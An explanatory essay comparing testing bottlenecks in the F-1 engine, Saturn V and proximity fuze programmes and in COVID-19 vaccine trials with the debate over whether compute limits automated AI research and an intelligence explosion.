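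Even at ten firings a week, waiting for instability to appear by itself would have been slow, because it was unpredictable and one stable firing proved little. An engine that became unstable in one firing out of 50 would still have about a 5% chance of completing 150 firings without instability. The engineers would need roughly 150 stable firings to be reasonably sure that a new injector's failure rate was below one in 50, and would have to start again after each change.

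The engineers triggered the fault deliberately instead of waiting for it to occur. Within a second of the engine reaching full power, they set off less than a gram of explosive powder in the chamber, which produced a pressure jump about as large as the chamber's normal pressure. They then measured how quickly the engine settled down, so every firing gave them a number they could compare between designs. According to NASA, this replaced the old method of running hundreds of tests to collect enough statistics.

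In early tests the oscillations continued for more than 1.6 seconds. The final injector, which had larger fuel holes and a different baffle arrangement, damped them in less than a tenth of a second. NASA approved it for flight in January 1965, two and a half years after the explosion of June 1962, and the engine qualified for crewed missions in September 1966. According to NASA, 65 F-1 engines flew on 13 Saturn Vs, and none of the engines had combustion instability. The engineers solved the problem without ever fully understanding its cause.

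The injector had limited how fast the engine could be developed, but the first Saturn V did not fly until 14 months after the engine had fully qualified. By then, other parts of the rocket were delaying the flight.

### Flying all the stages at once

The Saturn V had three stages, which fired one after another. In the autumn of 1963 NASA planned to add working stages gradually. The first flight, in March 1966, would have a working first stage with two dummy stages on top. The second, in July 1966, would have two working stages. A third flight would test all three, and a fourth would add the complete Apollo spacecraft. According to NASA, this sequence would have added 12 months of launch preparations, plus time to analyse each flight.

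George Mueller, who took over NASA's human spaceflight office that September, decided that the plan could not meet President Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing by the end of the decade. He also had to save money. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), Mueller proposed that the first Saturn V should fly with three working stages and a complete spacecraft. The Air Force had already used this approach, which he called "all-up" testing, on missiles. If two flights went well, astronauts could board the third Saturn V instead of the seventh.

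Von Braun's engineers were shocked. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, he recalled that experienced rocket engineers had learned the hard way not to make more than one major change between flights. With one change at a time, they know where to look when something goes wrong. Mueller's plan also put more hardware at risk, since a first-stage failure would destroy the other two stages and the spacecraft, where the old plan would have lost only dummies above the first stage. The first rocket and spacecraft cost about $180 million. Eberhard Rees, one of von Braun's deputies, was persuaded by the time Mueller's plan would save, because the old plan required crews to rebuild parts of the launch site for every flight.

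All-up testing delayed the first launch, because no stage could fly until all of them were ready. Mueller scheduled the launch for January 1967, ten months later than under the old plan, and it slipped by another ten months. In June 1967 technicians had to take the assembled rocket apart after inspectors found faulty welds in another copy of the second stage. A practice countdown that should have taken about a week took three. To learn as much as possible from the flight, NASA scheduled 4,098 in-flight measurements, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*.

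The first Saturn V finally flew on 9 November 1967, on the Apollo 4 mission, and nearly everything worked. Von Braun later admitted that he had not believed all three stages could fly flawlessly on the first try.

The second, Apollo 6, flew on 4 April 1968. About two minutes after launch, the whole rocket began to vibrate lengthwise about five times a second, an effect engineers call pogo. Later, a second-stage engine lost thrust and shut down. The command to close its oxygen valve went to a neighbouring engine by mistake and shut that one down as well. The rocket still reached orbit, but the third stage failed to restart.

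NASA found the causes without another flight. Temperature readings suggested that fuel had leaked from a thin line to the igniter of the failed second-stage engine, and the third stage's engine showed the same pattern. But at first the lines survived every test on the ground, even at pressures and vibrations beyond anything expected in flight. Rocketdyne then tested eight of them in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. In the earlier tests, the extremely cold hydrogen fuel had liquefied the air around the line's flexible section, and the liquid had cushioned it against vibration, which could not happen in space. Ordinary conditions on the ground had similarly concealed the foaming oil in the Thor and Jupiter pumps.

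Engineers replaced the flexible sections with bends in the pipe and used pockets of helium to absorb the pogo vibrations. They tested both changes on the ground in August 1968. The next Saturn V carried the Apollo 8 astronauts to the Moon in December, although no Saturn V had yet flown with the changes.

### Cycles and cycle length

Because each test depended on the one before it, the total time was about the number of cycles multiplied by the average cycle length (T ≈ n × c). Thor needed four cycles of about 60 days to reach its first full success, and Atlas needed two of about 95 days.

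Reducing one of these numbers can increase the other. The Air Force shortened its cycles by launching before it had repaired every missile, but risked needing more cycles because the same fault could destroy another missile. Mueller reduced the number of flights, but had to wait longer for the first and risk more on each. Ground tests can reduce both numbers by revealing faults in days instead of waiting for a flight, as long as ground conditions are close enough to those in flight.

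Mueller's schedule allowed nine months between the third Saturn V flight and the seventh, which is roughly the time he saved. If NASA had needed those four extra flights before it let astronauts on board, and everything else had taken as long as it did, the first Moon landing would have moved from July 1969 to April 1970, after Kennedy's deadline.

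## COVID-19 vaccines: waiting for infections in the trial

Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine, mRNA-1273, in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. The United States authorised the vaccine in December. Testing it in people took most of the eleven months in between.

The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making the coronavirus's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. Cells that take up the mRNA make the spike, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Scientists need only the virus's genetic sequence to design such a vaccine, and Chinese scientists put the sequence online on 10 or 11 January. Gigafact, a fact-checking site, dates the final design to 13 January. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that Moderna's scientists only started work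 that morning, so the exact number of days is uncertain. They could work so quickly because earlier research on related coronaviruses had shown how to hold the spike in the right shape. Moderna had also agreed with government scientists to do a practice run as soon as a sequence appeared.

### Eleven months of testing

Moderna finished its first batch for human use on 7 February and gave the first dose on 16 March, according to its press release *Phase 3 study being conducted in collaboration with NIH and BARDA*. Phase 1 compared four dose levels in 120 people, and phase 2 compared two in 600. Phase 3, which tested whether the vaccine prevented disease, had about 30,000 participants.

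The American company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed a similar vaccine on almost the same schedule. The table gives the 2020 dates for both vaccines.

| Step | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First human dose | 16 March | April |
| Phase 3 begins | 27 July | 27 July |
| First analysis of cases | 95 cases by 7 November | 94 cases by 4 November |
| Final analysis of cases | 196 cases by 21 November | 170 cases by 14 November |
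| Request for authorisation | 30 November | 20 November |
| US authorisation | 18 December | 11 December |

From 13 January, Moderna took 63 days to reach the first human dose, 133 to start phase 3, 103 to reach the cut-off date for its first result and 41 to get authorisation. The total was 340 days, compared with two or three for the design. The longest stage was between the first dose and phase 3, when the company chose a dose and prepared the large trial. Waiting for infections took less than a third of the total.

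### An event-driven trial

Both phase 3 trials gave the vaccine to half the participants and a placebo injection to the other half. Participants who developed symptoms took a test for the virus. In Moderna's trial, a committee that did not know who had received the vaccine then decided which illnesses counted as cases.

Such a trial is event-driven, meaning that the results are analyzed after a set number of cases, not on a set date. The final analysis of Moderna's vaccine required 151 cases, with earlier analyses planned at 53 and 106, according to a briefing by the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2020). The number of cases matters more than the number of participants. If only four of 30,000 people fall ill, three who got the placebo and one who got the vaccine, the difference could easily be luck.

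Each early look at the data adds another chance of getting a good result by luck, so the early analyses had to meet a stricter standard of evidence. The FDA also wanted an estimated efficacy (the percentage by which a vaccine reduces the rate of disease) of at least 50%, with a margin of error that ruled out anything below 30%.

By the time Moderna carried out the analysis planned for 53 cases, it had 95 cases, and 18 more were waiting for the committee's review. Of the 95, 90 were in the placebo group and 5 in the vaccine group. The estimated efficacy was 94.5%, with a confidence interval of 86.5% to 97.8%.

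### How long the cases take

For a trial split evenly in two, the time needed is roughly

T = E / (n × r × (2 − VE)/2)

Here *T* is the time the participants spend at risk, *E* is the number of cases the trial needs, and *n* is the total number of participants. The rate *r* is how often unvaccinated participants fall ill, per person per unit of time, and *VE* is the vaccine's efficacy as a fraction.

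The placebo half produces cases at a rate of *n*/2 × *r*. The vaccine half produces them at a rate of *n*/2 × *r* × (1 − *VE*), because the vaccine prevents a fraction *VE* of cases. The denominator is the sum of these two rates.

The FDA (2020) published the figures for Pfizer's trial in a separate briefing. From seven days after the second dose, there were 8 cases among 17,411 people given the vaccine and 162 among 17,511 given the placebo, so *E* is 170 and *n* is 34,922. The placebo group spent a combined 2,222 years at risk, so *r* is about 0.073 cases per person per year. With *VE* at 0.95, the trial produced cases at a rate of about 1,340 a year, and *T* is 170/1,340 of a year, or 46 days.

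This checks the arithmetic but isn't a prediction, since *r* comes from the trial's own results. It is also an average, and Pfizer's phase 3 took 110 days to reach its final count because people joined gradually and illnesses in the first four weeks didn't count.

The formula is more useful for estimating the wait under other conditions. The wait depends on the number of participants, the infection rate, and how well the vaccine works. With a useless vaccine, the trial would have reached 170 cases in 24 days instead of 46, because the vaccine would have prevented none. A highly effective vaccine therefore lengthens the wait for a given number of cases, but the trial also needs fewer cases to show that it works.

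### What money and effort could shorten

The companies could increase *n* by enrolling more people. Pfizer first enrolled about 30,000 people and then added about 14,000. The later participants contributed less per person, since many of them had spent little time at risk by the final count. The companies also needed many sites to recruit so many people quickly. Moderna's *Clinical Study Report mRNA-1273-P301* (2025) lists 99 sites, all in the United States. Pfizer used 152 sites in six countries, 130 of them in the United States, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020).

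They could also raise *r* by recruiting people who were likely to catch the virus. About 82% of Moderna's participants had jobs that exposed them to infection, and a quarter were healthcare workers.

Pfizer saved time between phases by running all three as one study. The 360 participants in phase 2 also counted towards the phase 3 result, so the company did not have to start again with new people.

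Manufacturing could continue during the trials if someone would pay for doses that might prove worthless. *Moderna timeline*, published by Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna, records a US government award of up to $483 million in April 2020. In May, Moderna agreed with the Swiss manufacturer Lonza to aim for up to a billion doses a year. Phase 3 had not yet started, and nobody knew whether the vaccine worked. General Groves had taken a similar risk when he built factories for the atomic bomb before Los Alamos had a finished design.

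Because manufacturing had started early, vaccination could begin soon after authorisation, but production then became the slowest step in protecting the population. A week after authorising Pfizer's vaccine, the FDA noted that supplies could not cover everyone allowed to have it.

### Waits that money could not shorten

Moderna's participants received their two doses 28 days apart, and Pfizer's 21 days apart. Because immunity then needed time to develop, Moderna counted only cases that began at least 14 days after the second dose. Moderna's first participant joined on 27 July, so no case could count before 7 September. This fixed wait took up 42 of the 103 days between 27 July and Moderna's first cut-off date, and collecting cases took the other 61.

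The FDA also required safety data, with at least half the participants observed for two months after their last dose. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, and two months was also the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) noted that nobody had data beyond two months when regulators first authorised Pfizer's vaccine.

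Because of these waits, even instant recruitment and unlimited infections would have saved Moderna at most about five weeks under the FDA's rule. If Moderna had recruited all 30,000 people on 27 July, they would have had their second doses on 24 August and completed two months of observation on 24 October. Moderna actually applied for authorisation on 30 November.

Infections and safety data accumulated in parallel, and by November the safety data were taking longer. Pfizer had 94 cases by 4 November, enough to show that the vaccine worked, but its main group of participants reached two months of safety observation only around 14 November. The company applied for authorization six days later. If infections had been only a little over a third as common, it would still have had about 62 cases by 14 November, enough for a first analysis under its plan. With a vaccine this effective, perhaps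 3 of those cases would have been in the vaccine group and 59 in the placebo group, which would have been convincing.

That margin owed much to a rise in infections that was outside the companies' control. Fink (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*, reported that COVID-19 cases rose in the United States and worldwide between 22 October and 10 December. Moderna's case count doubled in the two weeks after 7 November, partly because of the 18 cases already awaiting the committee's review and partly because of cases among participants who had only just passed the 14-day mark.

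### When an epidemic fades

By contrast, a trial of two Ebola vaccines in Liberia five years earlier had too few infections. Researchers began the trial, called PREVAIL, in February 2015 and planned to enrol about 27,000 people. The epidemic had killed thousands of Liberians the previous year, but by the time the trial opened the country had only a handful of new cases a week. The researchers stopped enrolment at 1,500 participants. They could still study side effects and measure antibodies, but they could not find out whether either vaccine prevented Ebola.

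More participants would not have rescued the trial. As *r* approaches zero, *T* grows without limit for any realistic *n*.

In neighbouring Guinea, where Ebola was still spreading, another team tested one of the same vaccines on the contacts of people who fell ill and on those contacts' own contacts. It vaccinated each group either immediately or three weeks later. The first results, in July 2015, counted only cases that began at least ten days after a group entered the trial. There were none among people assigned to immediate vaccination and 16 among those assigned to wait. The design raised *r* by concentrating on the people most likely to be infected next, but it too needed an ongoing epidemic.

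COVID-19 researchers worried about the same problem. In May 2020 Adrian Hill, director of the Oxford University institute developing another vaccine, said its trial had a 50% chance of producing no result because infections in Britain were falling. Oxford's vaccine went into trials in Brazil and South Africa the following month.

### Infecting volunteers deliberately

In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed using human challenge trials to avoid waiting for infections. In these trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the disease. Researchers had long done this with influenza and malaria. The engineers of the F-1 rocket engine had used a similar method when they set off explosives in the combustion chamber instead of waiting for the combustion to become unstable.

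A challenge trial can be very small. Suppose half of unprotected volunteers become infected after exposure. If 100 volunteers were split evenly between a placebo and a vaccine with 95% efficacy, about 25 people in the placebo group would catch the virus and one or two in the vaccine group. The trial would produce a result within weeks of exposure.

The main objection was that doctors had no reliable cure for COVID-19, so the researchers might kill or permanently injure a healthy person. Eyal and his co-authors replied that a trial could accept only healthy young adults, whose risk of dying was low, recruit them in places where many would probably catch the virus anyway, and give them excellent medical care. Other supporters compared the danger to that of donating a kidney, which people may accept to help one patient, whereas an earlier vaccine could save thousands of lives. These are good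 answers about the risk of death but weaker ones about long-term illness, since in the spring of 2020 nobody could tell a volunteer how likely it was.

There was also a scientific difficulty, because a vaccine that protected people in their twenties might work less well in the elderly, who needed it most. A separate trial could measure older people's immune response, but that would be only indirect evidence of protection.

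British researchers began infecting volunteers with the coronavirus in March 2021, when vaccines were already in use. They studied 36 unvaccinated people aged 18 to 29 to find a suitable dose of virus. Of the 34 in the main analysis, 18 became infected and none became seriously ill. Even this preliminary study took about five months to begin after the British government announced the programme in October 2020. A challenge trial could have produced an answer before November 2020 only if preparations had started by the spring.

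Even then, a challenge trial would not have brought authorisation forward by much. The FDA wanted safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people, far more than a challenge trial would include, and the two-month observation period it required was already ending after the trial had recorded enough infections. A challenge trial would have saved much more time if the autumn wave had not come.

The organisers of an ordinary vaccine trial can recruit where a disease is spreading, but they depend on it continuing to spread there. Lockdowns and other public health measures can slow the trial by preventing infections among the participants, which leaves fewer cases to count. The builders of the atomic bomb, by contrast, could order another reactor, and missile engineers could build another test stand. A test of an AI system on a months-long task is more like the vaccine trial, because it depends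 on how fast the outside world responds.

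## The view that compute sets the pace of AI research

In 2008, before today's AI systems existed, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that greater intelligence does not remove the need for experiments. His essay *Thinkism*, published on his website The Technium, disputed predictions about the Singularity, a moment after which machines would improve themselves so fast that technology would change beyond recognition. Some believers expected an AI smarter than humans to solve a hard problem in biology within hours and have working nanotechnology within days. Kelly expected "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appeared.

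Kelly called the belief that people can solve any problem by thinking about it cleverly enough "thinkism". He argued that nobody can work out how a cell ages just by reading everything published about cells, because only new experiments can provide the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly expected AI to speed up science, but only as much as experiments allowed.

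Thinking alone goes further in some fields than in others. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* by the economics writer Noah Smith (2026). Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for an experiment on living cells. AI research lies between mathematics and biology because it needs experiments but runs them on chips. So when people apply Kelly's argument to AI, they are mostly talking about computing power.

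### Chips as plutonium, training runs as test flights

The comparison with earlier crash programs works term by term.

| Earlier programs | AI research |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 and plutonium | Chips and the compute they supply for training and experiments |
| The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford | The company's whole fleet of chips, with its data centres and electricity |
| Flights of complete missiles | Near-frontier experiments |
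| Tests with other metals, or on a ground stand | Small experiments |
| Designing the bomb or missile | Thinking of ideas and writing code |

Los Alamos finished its uranium gun about five months before it had the uranium for it. On this view, AI companies are always in that position, with more ideas than they have the chips to test. Unlike uranium, chip time can't be stockpiled, because an unused hour is lost.

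Testing large models can take a great deal of compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained its GPT-4.5 model on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of both ranges give about 86 million GPU-hours, roughly 29,000 times what Owen and Bye gave each of their agents. An experiment a tenth of that size would take 8.6 million GPU-hours, so a company with 100,000 chips and no other use for them could run about 100 a year, no matter how many ideas its researchers had.

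Researchers need some tests of this size because some effects don't appear in smaller ones, which is also why missile engineers needed flights. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, James Tillman and Tom Davidson discussed breakthroughs that help only at large scale. One was the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. AI researchers with a small budget for experiments might test such an idea and wrongly reject it.

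### Where OpenAI's compute went

If experiments are the slowest step in AI research, AI companies should be spending heavily on them. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

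Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

These figures also show that a company could gain little by reassigning its chips. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024 and given the compute to its other research, that research would have had only about 11% more compute. Adding all the compute used to serve customers would have raised the gain to about 50%. To run several times as many experiments of the same size, OpenAI would have needed more chips.

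The estimates are very uncertain. The OpenAI figures come from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, and they include projections for the last months of the year. They also measure spending rather than calculations. Chips tend to be idle more during experiments than during a final training run, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix errors. Better-organised researchers could therefore get more calculations from the same chips.

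A step's share of a project's budget can differ from its share of the time. Los Alamos held up the plutonium bomb even though it accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's budget. Similarly, a company might spend most of its compute on experiments because they are the best use of it, even if something else sets the pace of its research.

### Interviews with five researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives more direct evidence about time. In March 2024 its interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. This would increase research labour 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would get extra compute to run the copies.

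Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint on progress in this scenario. One said compute was already the bottleneck, because there was a backlog of experiments. Another listed many parts of training that the copies could improve, but said they would still need compute to test the changes.

The researchers also estimated how long the copies would take to make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

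| Researcher | Ordinary progress | Time with the copies | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

All these speed-ups are far below 900. If the copies cut the time spent on thinking and coding to almost nothing, then by Amdahl's law a speed-up of 2 would mean that half of the original time went on steps they couldn't shorten, and a speed-up of 20 would mean that 5% did. But a 20-fold speed-up would still be enormous, so compute can be the main constraint on AI research without making it slow.

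The fourth researcher expected the copies to make three years' progress ten times as fast, but ten years' progress only about three times as fast. That would make sense if the copies soon used up the improvements that needed little extra compute. The first and fifth researchers instead expected larger speed-ups over longer periods.

The sample was only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks. The interviewees were also guessing about a situation that nobody had seen, at a time when AI agents could do much less research than they can now. Forethought considered them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Such researchers have less reason to look for obstacles, which makes their answers about the role of compute more persuasive.

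### Why automation may make the shortage worse

Automated researchers add to the queue of experiments and also need chips to run. In the interviewers' scenario, the company had extra compute, so the AI copies took none away from experiments. A real company might not have spare compute.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 of them to run AI researchers and 80,000 for experiments. If it doubles the number of AI researchers, it needs 40,000 chips to run them and has 60,000 left for experiments. Each researcher then has 62.5% less experiment compute. If the company had doubled a human staff instead, each person would have had 50% less.

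The size of this effect depends on how many chips the AI researchers use. If they need only 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, doubling the number of researchers reduces the compute left for experiments by about 1%. The effect would also shrink if the company found ways to run the researchers with less compute.

Forward Future, a newsletter about AI, made a broader version of the argument. It said that automation removes human effort as a limit, which companies already knew how to loosen, but leaves them dependent on computing power, memory chips and electricity, and that a faster research cycle would use more of all three. It had earlier written that "atoms", rather than intelligence, talent or capital, were the constraint on Anthropic's ability to run its best model cheaply.

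### How fast the supply of chips can grow

One of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected companies to respond to a compute shortage by using their AI systems to earn money for more chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has already committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

A company with enough money can outbid others for existing chips or rent them from a competitor, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, but the total supply grows only if manufacturers make more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: by improving software, designing better chips, or helping to produce more of them. Producing more chips has the longest delays because it requires new factories.

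Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is fast by the standards of most industries. At that rate, sales would still take more than seven years to grow 900-fold, the increase in research labour that the interviewers asked about. Epoch AI noted in May that investment in AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a faster expansion would require dramatic changes to the economy.

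### A model in which only compute matters

The strictest form of the view has a mathematical model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute, follows the rule

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*A* measures how good the algorithms are. If *A* doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the compute. *dA/dt* is how fast *A* is rising, and *E* is experiment compute. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly adding experiment compute speeds up discovery. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling experiment compute doubles the rate of progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Both exponents are greater than zero. The rule has no term for researchers, human or AI.

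Dividing both sides by *A* gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More compute raises this rate, while past progress lowers it by using up the easier ideas. The two effects balance when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculated that, with compute growing at its recent rate, getting halfway to this balance takes only months. After that, algorithms can improve faster only if experiment compute grows faster.

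Suppose λ and β are both 1. If experiment compute quadruples every year, so does *A*. If compute growth then slows to doubling every year, its growth rate has halved, because quadrupling is two doublings. *A* eventually slows to doubling every year too.

If compute then stopped growing, progress would continue but keep slowing down. Even with a million more AI researchers, the next doubling of *A* would take about 17 months, the one after that almost three years, and the third almost six.

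Whitfill and colleagues used the model to forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In the model, halving the growth rate of research and development compute would lengthen the doubling time to 14 months. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. Using those projections, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI agents will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

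To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms, so their differences come mainly from training compute. As compute rose, the time horizon rose at a similar rate in both families, broadly as the model requires. They considered this evidence limited because it covered only two families and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

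That test concerned training compute. It could not show whether experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and colleagues assumed because it was plausible and kept the mathematics simple. They acknowledged that the assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve themselves ever faster without more chips. The model therefore shows what would happen if compute set the pace, but provides no evidence that it does. Attempts to measure how easily research labour can replace compute have produced conflicting answers, including two from the same data in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

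### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science fiction writer, applied similar reasoning to fully automated research. An intelligence explosion would occur if each generation of AI built a better successor faster than the previous one had. Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

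Part of his case rests on physical inputs. Both training and letting a model think for longer have steeply diminishing returns, so each further step in ability takes a multiple of the resources that the last one took. Suppose each step takes 2.5 times the compute of the one before. If compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and nothing else changes, a company can take one step a year. To take two, it would need compute to grow by a factor of 6.25 each year, and automating the researchers wouldn't provide the extra chips.

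Smith also reported an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress required more research spending.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cited figures from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. If the relationship was steady, each doubling of tokens went with only about 7% more experiments. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern. But the researchers may have used most of the tokens for other work, or run larger and better-chosen experiments instead of more of them.

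Naam's estimate of five to ten times covers every kind of diminishing return, so it doesn't measure how much of the problem is due to chips. He said he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His argument that progress needs ever more resources is easier to defend than the strict claim that compute alone sets the pace. Smith quoted METR's conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress in late 2025. Naam cited a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI had been key to maintaining the current pace. If compute alone set that pace, more powerful AI would not have been needed to maintain it.

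## The view that AI experiments are too cheap and repeatable to set the pace

People who doubt that compute will set the pace of automated AI research often start from a difference between AI experiments and missile tests. Each missile could be flown only once, but the same chips can run thousands of experiments, many of them starting from the same model. These skeptics accept that chips are limited, but argue that faster and better researchers would learn far more from the chips a company already has.

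### How AI runs differ from reactors, flights and trials

The table compares an AI training run with the slow steps of the earlier crash programs.

| | AI training run | Plutonium reactor | Missile flight | Vaccine trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it uses up | Chip time and electricity | Uranium slugs | The missile | Participants, who can't start again unvaccinated |
| Copying | Exact copies of a model in minutes | Engineers must build another reactor | Same design, but each missile differs slightly | No two participants are alike |
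| Restarting after a failure | From any saved point | Possible once the fault clears | Needs a new missile | Needs new participants |
| Measuring | Any number in the model, at any step | Instruments at chosen points | Radioed readings until the missile fails | Results stay hidden until enough cases occur |
| Stopping early | Frees the chips for other work | Leaves little plutonium in the slugs | Destroys the missile | May leave the question open |
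| Running side by side | As many small runs as there are chips | Three reactors at Hanford | Three launch pads for Thor | Thousands of participants at once |
| Using the equipment again | For any other AI work the next day | For more plutonium | After repairs, if the missile hit the pad | For another trial |

If a training run goes wrong halfway through, a researcher can load a copy of the model saved just before the problem, change one setting and rerun that part of the training.

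Exact copies also make comparisons easier. Moderna needed about 30,000 participants partly because people differ so much in their health and exposure to the virus. Two AI runs can start from identical models and use the same examples in the same order, so most of the difference between their results comes from the change under test. Training still involves some random choices, so careful researchers repeat a run several times to see how much the results vary.

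Stopping unpromising experiments early can save a lot of compute. Suppose nine ideas in ten are bad, and researchers can recognise a bad one after a tenth of its run. Testing ten ideas then takes the chip time of 1.9 full runs (1 + 9 × 0.1) instead of 10, so the same chips can test about five times as many ideas.

These advantages shrink as the runs get larger. A near-frontier experiment can use much of a company's compute for weeks, so the company can't run thousands of them at once, and each restart takes a lot more compute.

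### The proximity fuze

At least one wartime crash program had cheap tests. In 1940, anti-aircraft shells exploded either when they hit a plane, which rarely happened, or after a time the gun crew set in advance. American physicists wanted a proximity fuze, a tiny radio in the shell's nose that would detect a nearby plane and set off the explosive. The physicist Merle Tuve led the work from August 1940.

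The fuze's radio circuit was fairly simple, but it had to survive being fired from a gun. The fuze had to withstand an acceleration 20,000 times that of gravity while spinning about 500 times a second, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). The radio needed glass vacuum tubes, and British scientists working on the same problem had decided that nobody could make a fuze rugged enough during the war.

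Tuve's group first dropped ordinary tubes onto concrete and armour plate to see whether they broke. Early in 1941 the group made a gun from a piece of gas pipe and fired it straight up from a farmyard, so that the homemade shells fell back into the field (Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*). *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes*, by Henry Porter, who worked on the project, describes how the testers looked for the holes the shells had made, dug the shells up with posthole diggers and took them apart to find out what had broken. One gauge used a small copper ball that the force of firing flattened. Another recorded the shocks of firing and landing separately, so the engineers could tell which had done the damage.

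At the height of the program, the testers often fired and recovered more than 600 shells a day. On their best day they fired 785 and recovered 770. Porter wrote that a full cycle consistently took two days. In that time, engineers examined the recovered fuzes, decided on a change and telephoned the factory, which built a new batch and sent it by rail for the next firing. Thor's first launches averaged about 60 days apart, long enough for thirty such cycles.

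Reliability rose quickly. In one early test of ten fuzes, Porter saw duds and premature explosions before one worked. On 29 January 1942, 52% of a batch went off correctly at the end of a five-mile flight, and in a later test 70% did. On 12 August the cruiser USS Cleveland fired the new shells at three radio-controlled planes and destroyed all three with four bursts.

The Navy ordered pilot production after the 52% result, because a shell that worked half the time was far better than the existing ones. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, lists Tuve's goals for his laboratory, including "Shoot at an 80 percent job; we can't afford perfection." At the end of the war, 70% to 80% of new fuzes worked.

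Safety required a much higher standard. A 1962 history, *APL and the VT Fuze*, reports that the program allowed no more than one explosion near the gun in a million rounds. To be reasonably sure of meeting that standard from test firings alone, the testers would have needed about three million firings without an accident. At 600 a day, that would have taken more than 13 years, so even very cheap tests can be too slow for measuring rare failures. They also tested the safety devices separately, spinning samples at the speed of a fired shell and checking them with X-rays.

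The date of the fuze's first use depended on when its parts were ready, not on the number of test firings. A complete fuze first worked at the end of a flight in September 1941, but the Naval Historical Center records that the last essential part, a clock to stop the shell from exploding near the gun, was ready only in the middle of 1942. The Cleveland's trial followed in August, and full production began in September. By mid-November, 5,000 finished shells were in storage in California, and the cruiser USS Helena shot down a Japanese bomber with one on 5 January 1943. Developing parts that could survive being fired had taken two years, while making the first large batch took about three months.

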